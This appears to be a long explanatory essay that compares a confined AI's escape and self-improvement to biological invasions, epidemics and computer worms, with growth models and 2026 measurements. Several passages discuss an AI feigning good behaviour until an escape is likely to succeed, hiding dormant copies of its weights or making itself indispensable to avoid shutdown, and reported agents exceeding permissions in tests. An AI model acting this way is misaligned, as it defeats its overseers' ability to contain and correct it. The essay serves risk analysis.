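Suppose a newcomer produces offspring at a rate *b* and dies at a rate *d*. Its reproduction number *R*, the average number of offspring it produces, is then *b*/*d*. Let *q* be the probability that its whole line eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either the newcomer's death, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or a birth, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). A birth leaves two individuals, and both of their lines must die out, which happens with probability *q*². So

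*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = 1/*R*. If *R* is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out. If *R* is greater than 1, it dies out with probability 1/*R*, since bad luck can finish off a tiny population even in a place that suits it. The probability that at least one of *N* independent introductions succeeds is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1/*R*)^*N*

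For *R* = 1.5, a single introduction has a 33% chance of succeeding. With five introductions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, because the probability that all five fail is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

| *R* | One introduction | Five introductions | Ten introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 87% | 98% |
| 3 | 67% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated leaks can make an unlikely invasion likely, even for an organism that barely replaces itself. In the field, ecologists find that alien populations are more likely to establish themselves when people introduce them more often and in larger groups, a combination they call propagule pressure.

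The percentages depend on the simplifications. If the number of offspring varies less between individuals (following a Poisson distribution, for example), a single introduction with *R* = 1.5 succeeds about 58% of the time. The variation was much greater with SARS. A few patients infected many people and most infected nobody, so most chains of infection died out early. A lone toad cannot found a population, because it needs a mate.

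### Why an AI breaks the model

The formula multiplies the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. Two infected travellers who land in different cities are nearly independent, but five attempts by one AI to leave the same box are not. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the box has a flaw the AI can exploit. If it has one, the first attempt succeeds; otherwise, all five fail. The overall probability of escape is therefore 33%, while the formula gives 87%.

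Dependence between escape attempts can also increase the risk. An AI that remembers its failures may learn from them, whereas a virus that dies on a laboratory bench passes nothing on to later viruses. If several companies run the same model behind similar barriers, one flaw could let out every copy at once, so the barriers would give much less protection than one would expect from their number.

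An AI might also wait for a good opportunity to escape. Pathogens leak when a pipe cracks or somebody skips a step, so a clean record is evidence of good containment. A laboratory with a 10% chance of a leak each year would have only about a 12% chance of going twenty years without one. An AI that expected to be shut down after a failed attempt would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of success. Twenty years without an escape attempt would then be as likely with weak containment as with strong containment. This applies only to an AI that can plan and has some reason to escape, and developers may not know whether theirs meets either condition.

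The need for suitable computers would limit an escaped AI's spread. A toad in Queensland finds food and water almost anywhere, but the largest AI models need many specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and somebody to pay for both. A copy that reached an ordinary laptop could be stored there without being able to run. An AI could therefore have an *R* below 1 outside its own data centre, at least until it could rent or steal more machines or persuade people to provide them. Cheaper chips and smaller models would raise *R*, much as a warming climate lets a tropical pest spread into new areas.

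*R* may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a confined AI could become dangerous before any copy of it escaped. Most organisms have to multiply before they can threaten a country, but a superintelligence running in one place might do damage through the people and systems it could reach from there.

### AI agents outside their tests in 2026

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left test environments and reached outside organisations' systems. All five come from the companies' own disclosures. One of the organisations reached was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The article also cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin,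 2026) reports that the institute and OpenAI disclosed new cases on the same day in August.

These incidents are good evidence against relying on ordinary test environments to hold a dangerous AI. Three leading companies had such failures with systems far from superintelligent, and a more capable AI would presumably find the same weaknesses at least as easily. If the agents had all stayed inside, that would have been much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would stay inside too.

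These test results are poor evidence of how a purpose-built box would perform. Developers often build test environments to measure what an agent can do, and include tools and connections that a stricter box would leave out. An agent that misuses a connection its testers left open has exceeded its permissions without breaking through any barrier. The 8% rate also comes from particular tests and can't be applied to a different model in a different box.

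When an AI agent reaches an outside system, the event resembles what ecologists call an introduction more than an establishment. The agent can act on somebody else's computer while its model still runs on its developer's machines, and it stops when the developer turns those machines off. Establishment would require a working copy that the developer could not switch off. The incidents also provide no evidence about whether an AI could improve itself explosively in confinement, which would have to happen first in the basement scenario.

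### Removing a pathogen or an invader

People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. International agencies declared the world free of rinderpest in 2011.

The reproduction number, *R*, helps to explain these successes. A disease declines once each case produces fewer than one new case on average. If a vaccine works perfectly and people mix at random, health workers can achieve this by immunising more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population. If each case of smallpox would otherwise have infected five people, that threshold is 80%. In practice, teams could often vaccinate fewer people by concentrating on the contacts of each patient. This was possible with smallpox because its rash was easy to recognise, it had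 no animal host, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Polio often spreads through people with no symptoms, and a global campaign that began in 1988 has not yet eradicated it.

A fast response can stop an outbreak well before eradication becomes necessary. In 1971 a Soviet weapons test released an enhanced strain of smallpox near the Aral Sea, and a passing ship carried it to port. According to Manheim and Lewis, the authorities quarantined thousands of people, halted traffic in and out of a city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. They prevented a large epidemic, but they already had a vaccine and knew which disease they were fighting.

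Eradication does not remove every copy of a virus. In July 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found old smallpox samples in cold storage while moving laboratories, decades after the known stocks were supposed to be in only two places. The laboratory had lost track of the vials. No one is known to have hidden them from inspectors, and the virus could not reveal or conceal itself.

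Attempts to remove animals are most likely to succeed on islands. IPBES reports that 88% of some 1,550 documented attempts on nearly a thousand islands succeeded. To clear rats from an island, a team must kill them faster than they breed, reach every breeding female, and then keep new rats from arriving by boat. The surrounding water makes that last task manageable. Success is rarer on larger landmasses, but British trappers cleared the coypu, a large South American rodent, from eastern England by 1989 after an eight-year campaign.

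Nobody has managed anything similar with Australia's cane toads. They occupy a huge area and breed fast, so survivors quickly repopulate any area that volunteers clear. An unfinished campaign can also favour the toads that are best at avoiding it. Once an invader has spread this far, governments usually settle for protecting particular places. Even complete removal would not bring back native species that had already died out.

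### Computer worms and the removal of an AI

Computer worms have been a public problem since November 1988, when a graduate student's experiment, the Morris worm, spread out of control. It infected an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators were able to share fixes and remove it within days partly because the internet was small and its operators knew one another.

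Later worms have been harder to eliminate. Conficker appeared in late 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a fix for the weakness it used, and spread to millions of computers. Companies and researchers worked together to cut the worm off from its controllers, so it did far less damage than they had feared. Yet security researchers were still finding it on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later. Old computers that nobody updates allow the worm to persist, much as an animal reservoir does for a virus.

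A software fix protects computers roughly as a vaccine protects people, and it reaches them much faster. Defenders can also exploit the way a program works. In 2017 a researcher greatly slowed the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the program checked before running. In 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and used them to send out an update that removed the program. The police could act in one place because Emotet depended on central servers, but a population of toads has no such centre.

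Computer worms are tiny, so almost any vulnerable computer can host one. A large AI model could run in far fewer places, and investigators could look for it in data centres with known owners and large electricity bills. In this respect, an escaped AI should be easier to remove than the Conficker worm, provided governments and companies were willing to shut down expensive machines quickly.

The other difference favours the AI. Defenders can take apart a worm's instructions at leisure, and neither WannaCry nor Emotet could work out what the defenders were doing and respond, but a capable AI might. It could leave inactive copies of its weights in storage, where they would use no electricity beyond the disk's, or make itself so useful to an organisation that its staff refused to switch it off. Removing every running copy would then not be enough, just as ending smallpox infections still left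 stocks of the virus in laboratories. Anyone holding a forgotten copy could restart the AI on any suitable set of chips.

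## How fast each hazard grows

Whether people can still remove an animal, a virus or a rogue AI depends largely on how much it has grown by the time they act. The growth of living populations slows as they use up food, space or hosts. Recursive self-improvement might instead speed up, even if the AI is confined.

### Populations and their ceilings

Biologists often describe a growing population with the logistic equation:

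d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of individuals, *K* is the largest number the environment can support, and *r* is the population's growth rate when it has plenty of room. (AI researchers use *r* for a different quantity, discussed below.) While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/*r* units of time. When *N* reaches half of *K*, each individual adds half as much growth as at the start, and when *N* reaches *K*, growth stops.

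The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in warm, rich broth. At this rate, one cell becomes about a billion after thirty doublings, which take ten hours. After a day the cells would weigh several thousand tonnes, but a millilitre of broth runs short of nutrients once it holds a few billion cells.

Epidemics are slower. In March 2020, COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days in several European countries. In a simple model, cases grow at a rate of (*R* − 1)/*D*, where *R* is the reproduction number and *D* is the average number of days a patient stays infectious. With *R* = 3 and *D* = 6, cases double about every two days. If people halve their contacts, *R* falls to 1.5 and the doubling time rises to about eight days. Even without intervention, an epidemic slows as more people become immune.

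Populations of large animals take years to double. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, an average doubling time of two and a half years. The herd had eaten most of its winter lichen by then, and three years later only 42 animals were left. Real populations can overshoot and crash like this instead of levelling off smoothly in the way the logistic equation predicts.

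Humans are the main exception to this pattern. For much of history the human population grew faster as it got larger, probably because more people came up with more inventions, which fed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that, if the trend continued, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked later in the 1960s and has since more than halved. An intelligence explosion would be a similar process, with AIs as the extra inventors.

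### A growth law for AI research

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of an AI takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve further. Once the AI does most of this work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as a population of bacteria does in fresh broth. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

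Economists have a version with numbers in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form, the level of software, *A*, grows at the proportional rate

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

When *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train an AI of a given ability. *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. *L*^*λ* corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power and *A*^*β* to his recalcitrance.

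A boxed AI is exactly the case in which hardware stays fixed. Suppose that the AI does all the research and that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many equally able AI researchers. Then *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

*r* = *λ*/*β* > 1

This *r*, the returns to software research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, the number of AI researchers in the box grows faster than the research gets harder.

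Suppose *β* = 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 121 months | 21 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. At *r* = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after 46 months, which no real software could do. Hardware of a given size must have a limit on what it can compute, so AI has a ceiling like *K*, but nobody knows how far away it is.

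Even though growth accelerates in this example, at *r* = 1.2 the first doubling to take less than a week is the 25th, nearly four years after the start. A fast takeoff would need a quicker start or a much higher *r*. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take less than six months. With a six-month first doubling and *r* = 2, ten doublings would take a year.

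Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial speed-up as a separate parameter. Their model also includes the returns to software research (*r*), the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from having many AI researchers work in parallel, because a million copies of an AI can't necessarily do in a day what one could do in a million days.

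### Estimates of *r*

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues from past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, meaning *r* could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is slightly above 1, but they allow for values well below it.

The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody measures *r* directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives *r* = 1, the threshold. The other estimates of software progress they collect range from a factor of 2.5 a year for the initial training of frontier models to a factor of 10 for all stages of development combined. If research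 effort still triples each year, those figures imply an *r* of about 0.8 and 2.1. The worked example takes ten years at the lower value and less than one year at the higher.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that claims of explosive growth need much stronger evidence than their supporters have offered. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a process speeds up only until its slowest step holds it back, and that physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. He also argues that performance at many tasks rises far more slowly than the computing power behind it.

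One of his examples is the computer chip. Economists have found that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does not imply that *r* is below 1. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which gives an *r* of about 5. The *β* term in the equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

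Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer, because *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues' findings imply that each doubling of computing or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. Ten doublings would add 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous change if it happened in a year, but each doubling adds the same number of points, so an explosion in *A* looks much less dramatic on the index. Nobody has settled whether each extra point matters more than the one before.

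### Bottlenecks inside the box

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which the simple model leaves out. Inside a box, the researchers and their experiments have to share the same chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and about 10% into final training runs.

How much a limit on experiments slows research depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer of them. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally to research, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of experiments stays constant. If the two substitute for each other moderately well, so that research effort follows the square root of their product, effort rises about 32-fold. If they are strong complements, so that effort follows their harmonic mean, it less than doubles. In 2025, Parker Whitfill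 and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth from how AI companies responded to changing prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments every time *A* doubles, the bottleneck eases as the AI improves. This reply holds only if results from small experiments carry over to large models.

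A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, because it found that software progress in AI had been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is the computing available for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further adds nothing until somebody supplies more chips. Under this rule, a boxed AI would stall however good its ideas were. They also offer a reading of the finding that is more optimistic about the AI's progress. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that do best on a fixed number of them, whereas a boxed AI would have every reason to do so.

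An AI that redesigns itself also needs time to train the new design. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by an engineer who considers a takeoff within days possible but unlikely, makes this argument and assumes that each new level of ability needs ten times as much computing as the last. If training a human-level AI takes as much computing as the engineer's high-end estimates, all the world's advanced AI chips could not have taken it one level further within a week. The chip count is out of date, since GPT-4 was among the largest models when the essay was written and the world's AI computing capacity now roughly triples every year. The argument still applies to a box, which holds only a small share of those chips. If an AI took three months to train and its successor needs ten times the computing, the same machines would need two and a half years unless better software made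 up the difference.

Confinement also cuts the AI off from two other sources of growth. Its developers might not give it new data, and some researchers think better data accounts for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress. A secret project also can't sell its AI's services and spend the proceeds on chips, as the large companies do, so it would have to rely on software. Cunningham and colleagues model the loop from sales to chips separately and show that it can drive acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

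Growth could also be real but uneven. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and the AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and they expect AI to be most useful where it can easily check its own work. An AI that had become very good at speeding up computer code might still be mediocre at persuading people or planning an escape.

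### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's researchers went from writing all their own code to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to handing whole files to AI agents. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and that each employee produces eight times as much code as before. These figures overstate the effect on research, because writing code is only part of the work and AI agents can produce a lot of code that adds little.

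Anthropic made a more relevant measurement when it compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. This is evidence that AI is taking over some research judgement as well as typing, although choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

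OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer and popular blogger, reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He suspects that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending indicates that researchers find the agents worth using, but it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

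METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the contest's 82 improvements add up to a 33-fold speed-up. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each further 1% gain. The AI models started from the March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. The task was hard because people had already found most of the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. The robot saves a lot of work at first, then has little left to do unless later versions can reach higher.

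Cunningham and colleagues combine figures like these in a rough test of whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which is *r*, and which they set at 1
- the increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch index
- the response of capability to better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5

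The product must exceed 1, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which gives an estimate of about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. By this estimate, the feedback was a little over half as strong as required. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

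The fourfold figure is thought to be too high, because workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's later review of Anthropic concluded that the pace of overall progress had roughly doubled. Both findings suggest that the feedback is weaker still. The least certain value in the calculation is *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year and research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, which the 9% figure exceeds. But the sudden growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster, which would lower *r* again.

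In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper predicts that the feedback will strengthen as models improve. The evidence suggests that AI speeds up AI research considerably but does not yet sustain an acceleration by itself. Much of the current pace also comes from growth in computing power and staff, which a confined AI would lack.

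### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about where AI growth would happen than about how fast it might be. In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, could start doubling every week to every month once machines could do human work. He expected this growth to involve many firms that traded with one another, while Yudkowsky pictured a single project in a basement.

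Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942, as one model of how an AI might improve itself. As the team added layers of uranium and graphite, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. After the last layer, each fission caused on average 1.0006 further fissions, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Similarly, an AI project might tinker for years with modest results until one more insight made its improvements self-sustaining. Fermi had calculated in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining, but no AI project can calculate the equivalent point in its own work.

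Under the growth law, whether a lead would widen depends on *r*. Suppose two isolated projects follow the worked example, but one starts six months before the other. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is eight times as efficient as its rival's if *r* = 1.2, twice as efficient if *r* = 1, and only 1.2 times as efficient if *r* = 0.8. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs both fast growth and either *r* above 1 or some other advantage that the leader can keep to itself.

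Hanson doubted that the leading project would be so isolated. Rivals hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and buy the same chips, and a leader that refuses to trade has to make everything itself. He also doubted that a single insight could be worth so much. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. In every academic field, the most-cited research papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. Big ideas do occur, but they depend on many small ones, as he had argued about Engelbart, and this smooths out overall progress.

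He concludes that if advanced AI were to arrive in a single step after an average wait of two centuries, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, so it would make sense to prepare now. If it instead needs thousands of small steps and researchers are only halfway through them, he argues that it is far less likely to arrive next year and that they will see it coming.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. The 82 improvements in the model-training contest each contributed about 4% on average, which is the pattern Hanson would expect. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the efficiency gain in large language models to a single change, the switch to the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Google published the design and its competitors adopted it within a few years, so it did not give Google control of the industry. Progress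 can therefore come in large jumps without being concentrated in one project. A project that kept a comparable discovery secret would be a better test of Yudkowsky's view.

Hanson was less successful at predicting dates. He said in the interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but seven years later AI systems were doing a considerable share of AI research. This suggests that he underestimated how far the field had come. It does not directly count against his claim that many organisations would advance together, which fits the industry of 2026 rather well.

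Critics of the local scenario also argue that the AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners fail to notice it growing, since the AI is not yet superintelligent at that stage. Defenders answer that ordinary ignorance would be enough, because developers often don't know what a model can do while they are training it and may discover some of its abilities only long afterwards. This answer is strongest if the growth takes days. Over the 35 months of the worked example, a competent team would have many opportunities to test its system.

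### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for a local takeoff in his 2025 essay. He expects somebody to discover another kind of AI that learns more like the brain and is far more powerful for the same amount of computing. He doesn't expect today's large language models to become superintelligent. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes thinks the right kind of AI would be easy to improve, while his opponents expect AI to become steadily harder to improve but the effort put into improving it to rise even faster.

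Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain must fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not found.

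He guesses that the new AI might need a thousand times less computing to train than the language models of 2022, and perhaps no more hardware than a gaming computer. He also guesses that once an AI seems clearly relevant, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. If he is right, the bottlenecks above hardly matter, and the work could be done in an actual basement.

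Byrnes expects so little warning because a brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, so it would look unimpressive until late in its development. Language models, by contrast, become useful early by imitating human writing. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to surpass it.

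The AI researcher Paul Christiano has long argued that such jumps are unlikely because, if a powerful method existed, somebody would already be using a weaker version of it. Developers can also use an AI's speed and its ability to copy itself to make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level, so they would see gradual progress through the human range. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare, but he points to simple ideas that people overlooked for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He adds that anyone who expects gradual progress must explain what would hold the new AI back after it had become impressive, and he cannot think of anything plausible.

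One commenter on his essay thought the brain was too messy to support the idea of a simple core, since a short genome can produce an algorithm that depends on a great deal of biochemistry. Another pointed out that several rival designs for language models perform about as well as the transformer but no better. This suggests that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, although the bottleneck might apply only to language models.

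A third objected to the hardware estimate because the brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, several thousand times the memory of a gaming graphics card. The comparison is crude, because an AI may not need a number for every connection in the brain. But *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* also estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, or 50 to 5,000 times as many as Byrnes guesses. The essay argues that evolution kept producing similar neural networks over hundreds of millions of years, so a dramatically better design is probably hard to find.

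The disagreement over hardware matters most for a confined AI. If the essay's estimate is right, only organisations with large data centres could grow a superintelligence in confinement, and outsiders could at least watch the data centres. By Byrnes's estimate, tens of thousands of groups could do it once the method was known.

The 2026 measurements do little to settle the question. They count somewhat against Byrnes's view that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, and he has since stopped saying that such models will "plateau". But his main prediction is about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. He guesses that it is five to 25 years away and expects it to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so a lack of visible progress is only weak evidence against him.

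## What selection does to organisms and to AI systems

Living populations change as they grow, because the variants that leave the most offspring make up a larger share of each generation. Some scholars expect AI systems to evolve in the same way and develop habits of wild animals, such as self-preservation and competition for resources. A confined AI that redesigns itself would also change as it grew, but through its own redesigns rather than through selection among offspring.

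### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply to AI:

- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- Some variants survive and reproduce more than others (differences in reproduction).
- Offspring inherit the traits that cause those differences (heredity).

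Australia's rabbits met all three conditions for natural selection after the authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. A few with some inborn resistance survived and passed that resistance to their offspring. Within about a decade, a test strain that had once killed 90% of wild rabbits killed only about a quarter.

Current AI systems also meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. Companies and hobbyists produce many models that differ in ability and behaviour. New models inherit a good deal from older ones, because developers retrain existing weights, train small models on the output of large ones, and reuse code and data. People run more copies of the models they like and retire the rest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can satisfy the conditions. But products in an ordinary market can too, so the conditions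 alone don't predict which traits will spread.

Evolution can also be more or less Darwinian. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success at reproducing depends on their own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating. AI differs from textbook Darwinian evolution in other ways. Developers borrow from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and a new model may differ greatly from the last one. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which changes to try and which results to keep.

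### Why a self-rewriting AI is not a population

A single boxed AI that edits its own code has a kind of inheritance, since each version builds on the one before. But there is only one individual, so there are no others for it to differ from or out-reproduce. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a commentary on a history of AI, makes the same distinction, saying that recursive self-improvement could cause problems but that "it is not replication".

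The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes this precise. For any trait *z*, it splits the change in the population's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

Here *f* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, *F* is the population average of *f*, and *z*′ is the average trait value among that individual's offspring. The first part is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second part is the average difference in the trait between parents and their own offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

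Suppose half the AIs in a population score 0 for evading control and half score 1, and the evasive ones leave three exact copies for every one the others leave. The covariance is 0.25, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation. With only one AI, the covariance is zero, so any change comes from the second part, the difference between the AI and the successor it designs.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces biology's random mutations with a branching tree of programs, in which each program designs its possible successors. Humans control fitness, meaning how much computing each program's descendants receive. In the simplest tree, each program has exactly one successor, as in the box. Fitness can then follow any course, even a steady decline to zero, because there are no alternative successors to select from.

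A boxed AI therefore need not evolve, and self-improvement alone is no evolutionary reason to expect it to have animal instincts. Boudry and Friederich extend this to a fast takeoff, in which an AI would plan its own changes instead of undergoing blind selection. Their argument doesn't show that such an AI would be safe. Many AI theorists expect self-preservation for a different reason, instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal.

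A confined AI doing research on itself might also write many variants of itself, test them and build on the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, does something similar with coding agents. It takes an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. If a confined AI worked this way, the box would contain an evolving population, and the tests would determine what that population evolved towards.

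Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that assessors ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it creates new instances without human help, keeps changes across generations, produces variation, faces selection pressures, and has access to the outside world. A lone AI that rewrites itself produces variation and keeps changes across generations. An archive of variants adds selection and perhaps new instances. Good confinement removes only outside access, so it would not prevent evolution within the confined system.

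### Hendrycks's argument and the case of the dog

The current dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argued that competition between companies and between countries already meets Lewontin's conditions. He expected organisations that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hold back, so that people would give up control step by step. He also expected the AIs that spread to tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or partners who can return a favour, and Hendrycks doubted that AIs far more capable than people would have either reason to treat people kindly. Digital generations can also be much shorter than biological ones.

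Boudry and Friederich think this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's definition covers any selection, including selection by a breeder with a plan, but the prediction of selfishness comes from what blind selection does in the wild. Hendrycks explained in an appendix that he ignored the difference because it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to which traits evolve. For generations, breeders have kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient.

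An AI can be called *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it copies itself without human supervision. These terms are borrowed from biology, where domestication is a matter of degree. House cats, for example, are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AIs for killing just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

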